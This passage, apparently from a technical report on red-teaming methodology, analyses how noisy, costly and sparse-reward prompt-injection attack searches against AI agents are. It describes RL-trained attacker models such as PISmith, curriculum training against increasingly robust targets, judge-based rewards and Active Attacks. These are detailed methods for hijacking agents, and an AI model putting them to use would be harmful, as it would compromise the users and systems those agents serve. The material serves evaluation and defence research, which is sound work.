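*The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a random seed controls the sampling but not these numerical differences. Software that keeps the order of operations fixed made all 1,000 answers identical. In a separate speed test, an improved version of this software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) measured an average slowdown of about 34% for a similar mode. Testers can choose to trade speed for identical answers when they run the model themselves, but usually not when they rent it from a provider.

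The environment varies too. A live website may reorder its search results between runs, and a busy tool may time out. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports results for one Claude model on the same command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench benchmark under six memory and processor limits. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones, and infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%. Tripling the strict limits cut errors to 2.1% without significantly changing the score, so testers can easily remove some of this noise. Terminal-Bench's maintainers later used the same method to recalibrate its limits. Anthropic staff also noticed that scores changed with the time of day, but they didn't measure the effect.

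Simulated people are another source of randomness. In *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026), a language model plays a con artist who talks to the target agent. The researchers ran each of three target models three times in each of two conditions, and the standard deviation of the attack success rate ranged from 0 to 11.5 points. They attribute all of this variation to the con artist's changing dialogue, although the target models may have contributed. Judging by the rates, the test sets probably had about ten and six cases, so a single changed outcome would move the result by 10 or 17 points.

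### How one token changes a whole episode

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) traces two runs of a coding agent on the same task at temperature 0. The runs were identical for 93 tokens. At token 94, one began a sentence about searching for a piece of code and the other began a sentence about checking the source. The first run then searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

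Early splits like this were normal. For one model, the median first difference came at token 5 at its usual temperature and at token 56 at temperature 0. Long episodes also give small differences many more chances to occur. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming out differently, two 500-token replies would differ about 5% of the time, but two episodes with 20,000 generated tokens would differ about 86% of the time.

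Even a perfectly reproducible seed would show only whether a text works under one set of random draws. The goal is to find texts that work often, and an optimizer could easily settle on one that works only with that seed. Two candidates also contain different words, so their runs can diverge as soon as the agent reads them. In *ERRAND* (2026), a study of agent memory, seeds fixed the simulated world but the hosted models remained nondeterministic, so the researchers based their claims on comparisons across seeds and never on single runs.

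### Measurements of identical runs

Scores for whole benchmarks are much steadier than results on single tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues combined three models, two agent programs and two temperature settings, and ran each combination ten times on 500 coding tasks, for 60,000 episodes in all. Each combination's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points across its ten runs. Temperature 0 did not reliably make the scores steadier.

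On individual tasks, the same agents were far less consistent. One of them solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five. So five attempts would include both successes and failures on about 37% of the tasks.

An agent's total score can vary little between runs even when its results on individual tasks vary widely. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times, and the overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, yet 16 of the 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), where eight agents each attempted every task three times, the standard deviation was 0.6 to 3.9 points for total scores and 6.9 to 13.2 points for one agent on one task. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model scored 0.80 in its first run and 0.10 in its third.

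Some overall scores are unstable as well. *AgentSWE* (2026) reports four or five separate measurements of the same starting agent on each of five benchmarks. The standard deviation ranged from 4.5 to 20.8 points across the benchmarks, though these estimates are rough because there were so few repeats.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) divides the variation in scores into differences between tasks and differences between repeated runs of the same task. On GAIA, a collection of tasks for general assistants, differences between tasks accounted for 30% to 77% of the variation, depending on the model. For the least consistent model, most of the variation therefore came from repeated runs of the same task.

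*SkillSafetyBench* (2026) ran 60 attack cases three times and found the overall success rate fairly stable. In 27 of 30 categories, the number of successes changed by at most one across runs. But each category has only two cases on average, so a change of one can be half the category.

An optimizer typically scores a candidate on one task or a handful, so the figures for single tasks matter most. Averaging over 500 tasks cancels much of the luck, but few testers can run 500 episodes for every candidate.

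### How many runs separate two candidates

Suppose candidate A works with probability $p_A$ and candidate B with probability $p_B$. Each run is then a success-or-failure draw, like the toss of a weighted coin. Over $n$ independent runs, the observed success rate of A has variance $p_A(1-p_A)/n$, and the same holds for B. The difference between the two observed rates has the standard error

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)}{n}}$$

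At 5% significance, the tester declares a winner when the observed difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens by chance in 5% of comparisons between equal candidates. To have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the true difference must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold. Setting $|p_A - p_B| = (1.96 + 0.84)\,\text{SE}$ and solving for $n$ gives

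$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)}{(p_A - p_B)^2}$$

For rates of 2% and 4%, the fraction is 0.058/0.0004, so $n$ is about 1,140. The table lists the money and time needed for this comparison and two others, using the office agent from the running example at 2 dollars and 20 minutes per episode.

| True success rates | Runs of each candidate | Total cost | Machine-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
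| 20% and 40% | about 80 | $320 | 53 |
| 2% and 4% | about 1,140 | $4,560 | 760 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | about 23,500 | $94,000 | 15,700 |

In every row, one candidate is twice as good as the other. When success is rare, the formula simplifies to about $23.5/p$ runs of each candidate, where $p$ is the weaker candidate's success rate. However low $p$ is, the tester has to keep running episodes until the weaker candidate has roughly 24 successes and the stronger one has 47.

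For a given success rate $p$, a success-or-failure score has variance $p(1-p)$ whether the episode takes five steps or 500. Longer episodes make the search harder because each run takes more compute and success is often rarer.

An optimizer doesn't need this much certainty at every step. Policy-gradient updates, for example, can follow noisy estimates and still improve the policy on average over many steps. But comparisons based on only a few runs often favor the weaker candidate. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six pairings of a coding agent and a model 52 times each on one task, which was to improve a program that predicts flight delays. When they compared two agents on the same model using three runs of each, the weaker agent came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Using nearly the same formula, they estimate that telling the agents apart would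 take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

### Why the top scorer looks better than it is

The errors get worse when a tester picks the best of many candidates. Imagine testing 512 texts that each work 2% of the time, with ten runs per text, for $10,240 in total. At least one text will almost certainly succeed twice or more, and there is a 36% chance that one will succeed at least three times. The winner will therefore appear to work 20% or 30% of the time instead of 2%.

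If one of the 512 texts is replaced with one that works 10% of the time, the new text has only a 26% chance of succeeding twice or more in its ten runs, while about eight of the ordinary texts will do so. The tester will usually pick an ordinary text and overestimate its success rate. This overestimation, called the winner's curse, arises because choosing the highest score also selects for good luck.

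Fresh runs of the winning text correct the estimate of its success rate. Another 100 episodes would cost 200 dollars and produce about two successes if the true rate is 2%, or about 20 if it is 20%. The original ten runs shouldn't count toward this total, because the text was selected for its results in them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) likewise warns against selecting the best run after inspecting the results.

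Testing on new tasks makes the check stronger. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reports its own test of this kind in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. Human testers developed attacks against an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using some of the user tasks in AgentDojo's office environment, and then measured the attacks on other tasks. On those other tasks, the best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best existing one. Luck in development cannot explain the result, because the attacks were not developed on those tasks.

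Selecting the top scorer also favors candidates whose scores are inflated by mistakes in the scoring. In the flight-delay study, ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules on data use, and those ten included the seven highest scores. In a search for agent failures, the highest scores may belong to texts that fool the judge. Rerunning those texts won't reveal this if the same judge scores the new runs. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes a chatbot attack evaluation with this weakness, in which one judge both chose the best response and decided whether it counted as a success.

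Candidates also need the same number of attempts for a fair comparison. When CAISI tried each of five attack tasks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, although the attacks had not improved. A candidate can therefore look better simply because it had more attempts.

### Repeated runs and early elimination

Repeating each evaluation reduces error without making the test less realistic, but halving the standard error takes four times as many runs. In the AgentDojo comparison by Hofer and colleagues, each text got six final runs, so the measured rate for a text with a true rate of 23% would have a standard error of about 17 percentage points. Their averages over many texts are much more reliable.

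Dropping candidates that look weak early reduces the number of runs needed. Suppose one of 512 texts works 30% of the time and the rest work 2% of the time. The tester runs each text ten times and drops every text that fails all ten. About 94 texts survive, and the good one has a 97% chance of being among them. Giving each survivor 40 more runs brings the total to about 8,900 runs, compared with 25,600 for running all 512 texts 50 times. The cost falls from about 51,000 dollars to about 18,000.

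The same rule is useless when success is rare. A text that works 0.2% of the time has a 98% chance of failing all ten first runs and being discarded, even if it works twice as often as every other text. A tester can also stop individual episodes early, for example once the agent has read the planted text and carried on with its task. This saves steps but misses any text that takes effect later.

Another way to reduce the amount of testing is to use fewer tasks. *DeltaSelect* (2026) compares versions of a coding agent on a fixed selection of tasks from a larger benchmark. Scores on the selection can track scores on the full benchmark even if the selection leaves out some of the abilities that the benchmark tests. Likewise, in an attack search, a text tuned on a small selection of tasks may fail on others.

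### Shared random draws

A tester can also give two candidates the same luck. If $R_A$ and $R_B$ are their scores in a pair of runs, then

$$\text{Var}(R_A - R_B) = \text{Var}(R_A) + \text{Var}(R_B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(R_A, R_B)$$

When both runs use the same random numbers and tend to succeed or fail together, the covariance is positive and the difference between their scores is less noisy. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) compared language models this way with up to 75% fewer samples. The method doesn't make the evaluation less realistic, because each model's average score stays the same. But the benchmarks consisted of single replies to knowledge questions, math problems and short programming tasks.

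In an agent episode, paired runs soon diverge. The 500th random number may determine a word in a search query in one run and whether the agent makes a payment in the other. The covariance then shrinks toward zero, and so does the benefit of pairing, as *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) explains for economic simulations. An existing remedy, which *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) analyzes for agent training, ties each random draw in the environment to an event instead of its place in the sequence. For example, the first calendar request could time out in both runs, even if one agent had already made three extra searches. The paper also gives an example in which pairing does not reduce variance.

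Even perfect pairing has limited value. Suppose the 4% text succeeds in every paired run where the 2% text does. The difference within a pair is then 1 for 2% of pairs and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.0196 instead of 0.058, and the tester needs about 385 pairs instead of 1,140. For rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, perfect pairing still requires about 7,800 pairs, or $31,000. Pairing also requires the tester to control the model's random draws, which hosted services often don't allow.

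### Simulated tools and actions that cannot be undone

Recorded tools return saved responses, and simulated tools run a simplified copy of the real service. Both remove changing web pages and network delays, and make it easy to start over. But the agent's model still introduces randomness, so the attacks in CAISI's tests, which used AgentDojo's simulated tools, could succeed on one attempt and fail on another.

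Recordings only work while the agent does what it did before. If a new text leads it to open a page that nobody saved, the program has to return an error, invent a response or contact the real site. This is a serious limitation in a search meant to change the agent's behavior. A language model simulating the tool can respond to any request, but it adds its own randomness and may contradict its earlier answers.

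Simulations can also leave out details that decide whether an attack works. A simulated bank might accept a transfer that a real one would hold for a second confirmation. CAISI tested one set of attacks more realistically by giving the agent a command line in an isolated Linux system, where its commands really ran but could not damage anyone's computer.

Without such a copy, one run can spoil the next. If the first candidate leads the agent to delete a folder, the agent can't leak that folder when the second candidate is tested. The runs are no longer independent, so the sample-size formula doesn't apply. Restoring the environment after every run fixes this but takes time. If each reset took ten minutes, the comparison between 2% and 4% would need 380 machine-hours on top of its 760.

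Resetting the environment can't undo an email that has reached a stranger or a payment that has left the bank. A tester can instead search in a simulation and try only the few best candidates on the real system, with a program that blocks the last action before it takes effect. The program records that the agent tried to send the money, but the tester won't learn whether the bank would have stopped the transfer or what the agent would have done next.

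## How can an attacker learn when almost every attempt fails?

Repeated runs can show which of two texts works better only if at least one of them sometimes works. Early in a search against a strong agent, often neither does. A text that the agent ignored and a text that almost worked both score 0, so an optimizer can't use the scores to choose between them, and an attacker model in training has no successful attempts to imitate.

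### How length makes success rare

Suppose an attack works only if ten of the target agent's decisions all go the attacker's way. The agent has to open the right message, act on it, find the right file, pick the right tool, and so on. If each decision goes the attacker's way with probability one half, independently of the others, the attack succeeds with probability

$$0.5^{10} = \frac{1}{1024} \approx 0.1\%$$

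As the number of decisions grows, the overall chance of success falls to almost nothing, even with good odds at each one. If the attacker had to succeed at all 60 of the office agent's tool calls, an 89% chance at each would give an overall success rate of only about 0.1%.

These figures depend on independence, which real episodes often violate. The general rule multiplies conditional probabilities, where $d_i$ means that decision $i$ goes the attacker's way:

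$$P(\text{success}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(d_i \mid d_1, \dots, d_{i-1})$$

An early error by the agent can make later errors more likely. If the agent mistakes the planted text for part of its task half the time, and each of the nine later decisions then favors the attacker 95% of the time, the attack succeeds in about 32% of episodes. This dependence can also hurt the attacker, for example when an agent notices one odd instruction and distrusts everything it reads afterwards.

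Longer episodes even help the attacker when the agent only has to lapse once. An agent that reads the planted text at ten different steps, with a 1% chance of obeying each time, obeys at least once in almost 10% of episodes. The number of decisions that must all go the attacker's way therefore matters more than the number of steps.

Some evidence suggests that multi-step attacks are harder. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained attacker models for two benchmarks. InjecAgent tests a single decision, while an attack in AgentDojo has to end in a correct, completed action. Against GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, one attempt succeeded 95% of the time on InjecAgent and 24% on AgentDojo. But the AgentDojo attacker had trained on only one of AgentDojo's four environments. When the researchers added training cases from another agent benchmark, its success rate rose to 52%, so narrow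 training explains a good part of the gap.

### What a group of attempts can teach

Most recent attackers learn through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a version of the policy-gradient update. For each case, the attacker writes $K$ different texts, the tester runs each one, and GRPO compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

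Here $\bar r$ is the group's average reward, $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The update makes texts with a positive advantage $A_i$ more likely and texts with a negative one less likely. With one success in a group of eight, the successful text gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each failure gets about −0.38.

If all eight texts fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The same happens if all eight succeed. An informative group is one that contains both successes and failures. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, all $K$ fail with probability $(1-p)^K$ and all $K$ succeed with probability $p^K$, so

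$$P(\text{informative}) = 1 - (1-p)^K - p^K$$

The table applies this to groups of eight, at the office agent's price of 2 dollars per episode.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance that a group is informative | Episodes per informative group | Cost per informative group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 8 | $16 |
| 10% | 57% | 14 | $28 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 104 | $207 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | about 1,000 | about $2,000 |

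Larger groups don't solve the problem. When $p$ is small, the chance of an informative group is roughly $Kp$, and each group uses $K$ episodes, so the tester needs about $1/p$ episodes per informative group whatever $K$ is. Training needs many such groups, and at a success rate of 0.1%, a hundred would cost about 200,000 dollars.

Researchers who train models on mathematics sometimes discard uninformative groups and draw new cases. This works when many problems are moderately difficult. Yin and colleagues point out that it would discard almost the whole batch against a strong defense.

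### Learning from a few successes

PISmith, a training method from Yin and colleagues, is for attackers that only occasionally succeed. They tested it mainly on Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model with a version of the SecAlign defense built in. The attacker, a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters, trained on 100 question-answering cases with 15 texts per group. Ten passes over these cases take about 15,000 attempts, which would cost $30,000 with the office agent.

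Ordinary GRPO had two problems. First, the attacker's entropy, a measure of how varied its output is, collapsed after the first few successes. The attacker kept producing near-copies of the successful texts and stopped exploring before it found anything that worked broadly. Second, even when the researchers kept the output varied, the attacker learned slowly because failures far outnumbered successes in each update.

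PISmith rewards the attacker for varied output whenever entropy falls below a threshold, and the reward is larger when successes are scarce. The threshold matters because an attacker that maximizes variety without limit writes gibberish. PISmith also multiplies the advantage of each successful text by

$$\gamma = 1 + 4 \times \frac{0.5 - \bar r}{0.5}$$

whenever fewer than half of the group's attempts succeed. With one success in 15, $\gamma$ is about 4.5. In ordinary GRPO, the positive and negative advantages in a group always add up to zero, so that one success counts exactly as much as the 14 failures together. With PISmith it counts 4.5 times as much.

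Across 13 collections of question-answering and document tasks, the average success rate of a single attempt was 5% with ordinary GRPO, 9% with the extra weight alone, 57% with the variety bonus alone and 87% with both. RL-Hammer, an earlier method that the PISmith paper used for comparison, reached 48%. It trains one attacker against an undefended model and the defended target at the same time, so that the undefended model supplies some early successes. Each attempt involved a single reply, which a language model graded, so the results show that PISmith copes with a strong defense but don't show whether it copes with a long episode.

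Neither of PISmith's additions can help the attacker learn from a group in which every text fails. Each text's advantage is zero, so multiplying it by 4.5 has no effect. The variety bonus can still change the attacker, but it doesn't indicate which changes help.

### Starting from no successes

In *Climbing the Hill*, a follow-up from September 2026, Yin, Jin and colleagues ran into this problem, which they call a cold start. They trained the same four-billion-parameter attacker against two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra, which is harder to attack. They used AgentDyn, a benchmark with 60 agent tasks and 560 attack cases involving shopping, GitHub and daily life. They trained the attacker on only the GitHub cases and tested it on all 560, with ten texts per case.

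PISmith scored 0% when trained directly against either model, even when one success in ten attempts was enough to count. RL-Hammer also scored 0%, even though its second target was undefended.

Their remedy was to train the attacker on a curriculum of increasingly robust target models. Once the attacker was good at attacking one model, they carried its weights over and trained it against the next. The cases, the training method and the attacker's instructions stayed the same. The table shows the results over the whole benchmark.

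| Sequence of training targets | Tested on | One attempt | At least one of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna only | Luna | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Luna | Luna | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna | Luna | 66.3% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | Luna | 69.6% | 93.8% |
| Terra only | Terra | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano, Terra | Terra | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% |

The choice of the first target made a large difference. An attacker that started on GPT-4o-mini learned to beat it, but almost nothing it had learned worked on Luna, so it again had almost no successes to learn from. In one case the researchers examined closely, this attacker openly contradicted the user's request, a tactic that robust models have learned to reject. The attacker that started on GPT-5-nano had found a less confrontational approach, which it refined in later stages. This difference in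 approach fits the results, but one case can't establish that it is the general reason for them.

The researchers recommend freezing the attacker before each stage and testing whether it ever succeeds against the next target. The attacker from the GPT-5-nano stage failed in all 1,800 attempts against Terra, ten on each of the 180 GitHub cases. After training on Luna as well, it succeeded in 1.9% of attempts and on 6.1% of cases, which was enough to start training against Terra. At the office agent's price, such a test would cost $3,600, much less than a failed training run.

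The early successes were also unevenly spread. Those two percentages correspond to about 34 successes on only 11 of the 180 cases. If every case had had the same 1.9% chance, ten attempts would have produced a success on about 17% of cases. The formula for informative groups can therefore be too optimistic when applied to an average success rate, which is why Yin and colleagues average over cases in their version. With groups of ten, only about one group in 16 would have been informative at the start of the Terra stage, yet training still succeeded.

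The attacker also worked on models it had never trained against. Its success rate with ten attempts was 47.3% on GPT-6-Luna, 21.8% on Gemini-3.6-flash and 95.4% on a small DeepSeek model. Further training raised its rate against Meta's Muse-Spark-1.2 from 35.5% to 82.3%. A tester may therefore need to do the staged training only once, and can start from the trained attacker when a new model comes out. On GPT-5.6-Sol, the most robust model in its family, the rate was 7.3%. That is probably enough to begin another stage of training, but the researchers couldn't afford to run it.

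### What the curriculum leaves untested

The attacker that scored 0% was a small model. A frontier model writing the planted texts might occasionally succeed against Luna in its first attempts, and the tester would then need no stepping stones. The experiments did not vary the attacker's size, so it is unclear how much of the cold start came from Luna's robustness and how much from the attacker's weakness.

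These results also give little evidence about longer episodes. The curriculum made the targets harder to fool but left the episodes unchanged, and Yin and colleagues do not report how many tool calls the episodes took or how success changed with that number. The attacker wrote one text before each episode and then did nothing more. In the case they describe in detail, the attacker tried to get the agent to post one GitHub issue. A goal that takes ten correct actions in a row could bring back the cold start, even with a target that the attacker can otherwise fool.

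A natural extension would be to train on short episodes first and lengthen them gradually. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested something similar on a puzzle in which a small language model had to find the path from the center of a star-shaped graph to a given endpoint. On graphs with ten branches of ten nodes each, the model never produced a correct answer, and ordinary reinforcement learning did not help.

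Mixing graphs with five branches of five nodes into the training set fixed the problem without any change to the training method. Two other kinds of easy graph did not help. With two branches of five nodes, the model learned to explore only two branches before answering. With five branches of two nodes, it learned to look up the answer in the list of connections and never learned to backtrack. In both cases it solved the easy half of the training set and failed on the hard half.

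If the same holds for attacks on agents, a shorter episode has to require the same skills as the long one. If the short version places the planted text right before the payment, the attacker may learn to trigger an immediate payment but never learn to write text that still influences the agent 40 steps later. The puzzle involved one model with 1.5 billion parameters and no tools, so applying the result to agents remains a conjecture.

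### Rewards for partial progress

When almost every attempt scores zero, a tester can also give partial credit for outcomes that are more common than full success. For example, an attempt might score 0.5 when the agent calls the right tool with the wrong details and 1 when it completes the attacker's goal. This helps if the texts that earn partial credit are also closer to working.

They may not be. Imagine that text A gets the agent halfway in 60% of episodes but never further, while text B gets it halfway in 10% and all the way in 5%. Their average rewards are

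$$A: 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.30 \qquad B: 0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.05 \times 1 = 0.10$$

The optimizer ranks A above B by three to one, although A never works. B would rank higher only if partial credit were worth less than 0.1, and the tester can't know this threshold before seeing which texts succeed.

Some benchmarks already have a measure of this kind. WASP, which tests browser agents on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, records when planted text diverts an agent from the user's task, even if the agent never fulfills the attacker's goal. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) counts such diversions as successful attacks to test a defense cautiously. This makes sense for a defender because blocking every diversion is a stronger result than blocking every completed attack. But if the same measure were used as a training reward, it would teach an attacker to confuse agents.

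In reinforcement learning more generally, *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) also found that making rewards denser sometimes lowered the success rate. Learning suffered in particular when a necessary subtask earned no immediate reward and the payoff came much later. In an attack, getting the agent to open a harmless-looking file may be such a subtask, and a tester who doesn't know that it matters won't reward it.

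A judge can score texts without a list of subtasks. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) introduces AutoInject, in which the judge, a language model, compares each new text with the best one so far and estimates the probability that the new one is more likely to work. This score varies even when both texts have failed. The attacker, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, receives a weighted sum of this score, the real result of the attack and, where available, a measure of whether the agent still completed the user's task. The weight on the comparison changes during training so that the comparison guides the attacker early on without dominating the real results later.

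The comparison helped most where success was rare. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, with a budget of 260 attempts per case, it raised the success rate against GPT-5-nano from 25.0% to 36.6%. Against GPT-4.1-nano, an easier target, it raised the rate only from 95.1% to 97.7%. Even without training or comparisons, though, the attacker succeeded on 17.4% of the GPT-5-nano cases by writing many texts and keeping the best, so it did not have to start learning from zero successes.

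The judge in AutoInject compares the texts of the attacks, so its score reflects how convincing GPT-4o-mini rates them. If no attack succeeds, nothing corrects these scores, and they can keep rising without the attacker getting any closer to a completed action. Hofer and colleagues had already found that about half of the successes their TAP judge reported on Qwen3-4B were false.

Token probabilities, which GCG optimizes, are the densest signal, since they change with almost every edit. But an agent can become much more likely to agree and still rarely make the right tool call, a gap Chen and colleagues also point out. Suppose a new wording raises the probability that the agent agrees from 1% to 60%, but the agent makes the correct call in only 1 of every 1,000 episodes in which it agrees. The success rate also rises sixtyfold, but only from 0.001% to 0.06%, so a tester would still need about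 1,700 episodes on average to see one success.

Prakash and Buvanesh tried three training methods with denser rewards or more exploration on their ten-by-ten graphs, and all three failed. Two of them score intermediate steps by how often the model succeeds from that point on, so when it never succeeds, every step scores zero. The researchers then had stronger models finish the puzzles. This produced nonzero scores for 50% to 60% of steps, but the trained model still solved nothing and often ended up repeating characters. They suspect that the stronger models were too different from the trained model.

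On present evidence, easier targets help an attacker starting with no successes more than denser scores do. A success against a weaker agent is a completed action, which the tester can check in the final state. Partial credit and judges seem more useful once real successes begin to appear and can be used to correct them.

### Why an attacker repeats its first success

When an attacker finally finds a text that works, the policy gradient makes that text and others like it more likely. These earn more rewards, which makes them more likely still, so the attacker tries other approaches less and less, even ones that would also have worked.

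Even a perfect optimizer would end up there, because the average success rate is highest when the attacker always uses its single best approach. Many training methods soften this with a penalty for moving away from the original model. *Active Attacks* gives the best possible attacker under such a penalty as

$$\mu^*(x) \propto \mu_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{\,r(x)/\beta}$$

where $\mu_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the original model's probability of writing text $x$, $r(x)$ is the average reward of $x$ and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Take two kinds of text that the original model writes equally often, one working 50% of the time and the other 40%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best attacker writes the first kind about 2.7 times as often as the second. With $\beta = 0.01$, it writes the first about 22,000 times as often, and the tester will probably never see the second. A stronger penalty preserves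 variety, but it also holds the attacker close to a model that, in a cold start, doesn't know how to attack.

Repeated use of one attack makes results look broader than they are. Chen and colleagues noticed an odd token pattern recurring in AutoInject's texts and trace it to the examples in the attacker's prompt. The pattern compromised up to 70 combinations of user task and attack goal on Gemini-2.5-flash, but a developer may have only one flaw to fix.

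*Active Attacks* counters the repetition by changing the target. The attacker trains for a while, and the tester collects the texts that worked. The tester fine-tunes the target to refuse those texts, so they no longer earn a reward. The tester then resets the attacker to its original weights and starts again. Because the easy successes disappear first, each new attacker has to look for harder ones. In the experiments, the variety of attacks stopped growing after about five rounds.

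*Active Attacks* was compared with GFlowNet training, which already tries to preserve variety by teaching the attacker to write texts with probability proportional to their reward. Even so, three sample prompts from the GFlowNet attacker were all about finding out where someone lives. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a target on the GFlowNet attacker's prompts and another on those from *Active Attacks*, then tested each copy against the other method's prompts. The *Active Attacks* prompts succeeded 31.28% of the time, and the GFlowNet prompts 0.07%. The paper's headline gain of more than 400 times is the ratio of these two rates, not an improvement in one attacker's success rate. Fine-tuning the target added about 6% to the training time.

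These experiments used single replies from small chat models, where the untrained attacker could soon find something that worked, so resetting it sets it back little. With an agent, each reset could bring back the cold start, against a target that has just become harder. The curriculum of Yin and colleagues instead carries the attacker's weights forward to each harder target, which preserves its skill but may also preserve its habits. As a compromise, a tester could keep the attacker's weights and fine-tune the target against each approach as it appears.

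Either version requires fine-tuning the target, which developers can do but outside testers usually can't. The developer also has to try each new attack on the original agent, because the fine-tuning itself may have created the weakness it exploits.

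## How can an optimizer tell which step mattered?

Once an attacker model begins to succeed, the optimizer has to identify which of the attacker's choices to reinforce. The difficulty depends mainly on how many choices the attacker made, and much less on how many steps the target agent took.

### One decision or many

An attacker that plants one text before the episode begins makes one decision. The target may then take 60 steps, but the attacker chooses none of them, so the policy gradient has only one term, $R(\tau)\,\nabla_\phi \log \mu_\phi(x)$. The attackers in PISmith, AutoInject and the curriculum experiments all worked this way. All the tokens in a text share one reward, so it is still unclear which words mattered, but that problem grows with the length of the text, not the length of the episode.

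Such an attacker would still benefit from knowing where an attempt failed. If the agent read the text and ignored it, the wording has to change. If the agent accepted the instruction at step 3 but opened the wrong file at step 20, the wording may be fine, but the description of the file may be too vague.

Locating the failure automatically is difficult. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) labels every step of 12,536 synthetic episodes as serving the user, containing the planted text, serving the attacker or showing the agent refusing. A simple classifier based on surface features recognized 88.0% of the attacks in which the agent served the attacker from the planted text onward. It recognized only 23.1% of those in which the agent first carried on normally, and 8.2% of those in which the agent soon returned to the user's task. These episodes average fewer than six steps. The paper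 also cites an earlier collection of ordinary failures in multi-agent systems, where the best automated method found the decisive error only 14.2% of the time.

A tester's job is easier than a monitor's because the tester knows where the text is and which actions it was meant to cause. A short program can often check the log for the last of those actions that took place.

When an attacker sends messages at many turns, the optimizer also has to divide the credit for a success among them.

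### How noise grows with the number of decisions

Suppose the attacker sends $T$ messages, one at each step. The score-function identity gives this estimate of the gradient from one episode:

$$\hat{G} = R(\tau) \sum_{k=1}^{T} \psi_k, \qquad \psi_k = \nabla_\phi \log \mu_\phi(u_k \mid z_k)$$

As before, $u_k$ is the $k$-th message and $z_k$ is what the attacker had seen before writing it. The same weights $\phi$ produce every message, so all $T$ terms update them. Each $\psi_k$ averages to zero over the messages the attacker could have written, because their probabilities always add up to 1. A message therefore contributes to the average gradient only if it affects the reward.

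Now suppose that only message $m$ affects the outcome. The average of $\hat{G}$ is then $\mathbb{E}[R\,\psi_m]$, however long the episode is. The other $T-1$ terms average to zero, but they still enter the sum every time an attack succeeds. For a single weight, let $v$ be the variance of each $\psi_k$ and $p$ the success rate. If the terms are roughly uncorrelated, their variances add up:

$$\text{Var}(\hat{G}) \approx T\,p\,v$$

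Averaging over $N$ episodes divides this variance by $N$, so $N$ has to grow in proportion to $T$ to keep the error at a fixed fraction of the signal.

The example with texts A and B can be extended to 60 turns. At every turn the attacker writes a message of type A or type B, and a single parameter sets the probability of A, currently 0.5. Each $\psi_k$ is $+0.5$ or $-0.5$, so $v = 0.25$. At one turn, A leads to success in 10% of episodes and B in 2%. The choice at the other 59 turns makes no difference. The average success rate is 6%, and the true derivative is 0.02, as it was for a single text. The variance of the estimate from one episode is

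$$60 \times 0.06 \times 0.25 - 0.02^2 \approx 0.90$$

For a standard error of 0.01, half the size of the signal, the tester needs $0.90 / 0.01^2 = 9{,}000$ episodes. An attacker that acted only at the decisive turn would need about 146. At the office agent's price, one estimate of one derivative would cost 18,000 dollars instead of 292. If every step costs the same, longer episodes also cost more each, so the total cost grows roughly with $T^2$.

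*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, gives the same scaling and says the signal-to-noise ratio is roughly 100 times worse at 100 turns than at one. That figure matches the scaling if noise means variance; the standard error is only ten times larger. Zhang also cautions that no multiplier based on length alone holds universally. The derivation assumed one decisive message. If many messages help, their contributions add up and the signal grows as well. If successful episodes tend to contain the same kind of choice throughout, the terms are correlated, and both the signal and the noise grow faster.

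### What baselines and value estimates change

A baseline is a number $b$ that the optimizer subtracts from the reward. It leaves the average gradient unchanged, since each $\psi_k$ averages to zero. With the average reward as the baseline, the variance becomes

$$\text{Var}(\hat{G}) \approx T\,p(1-p)\,v$$

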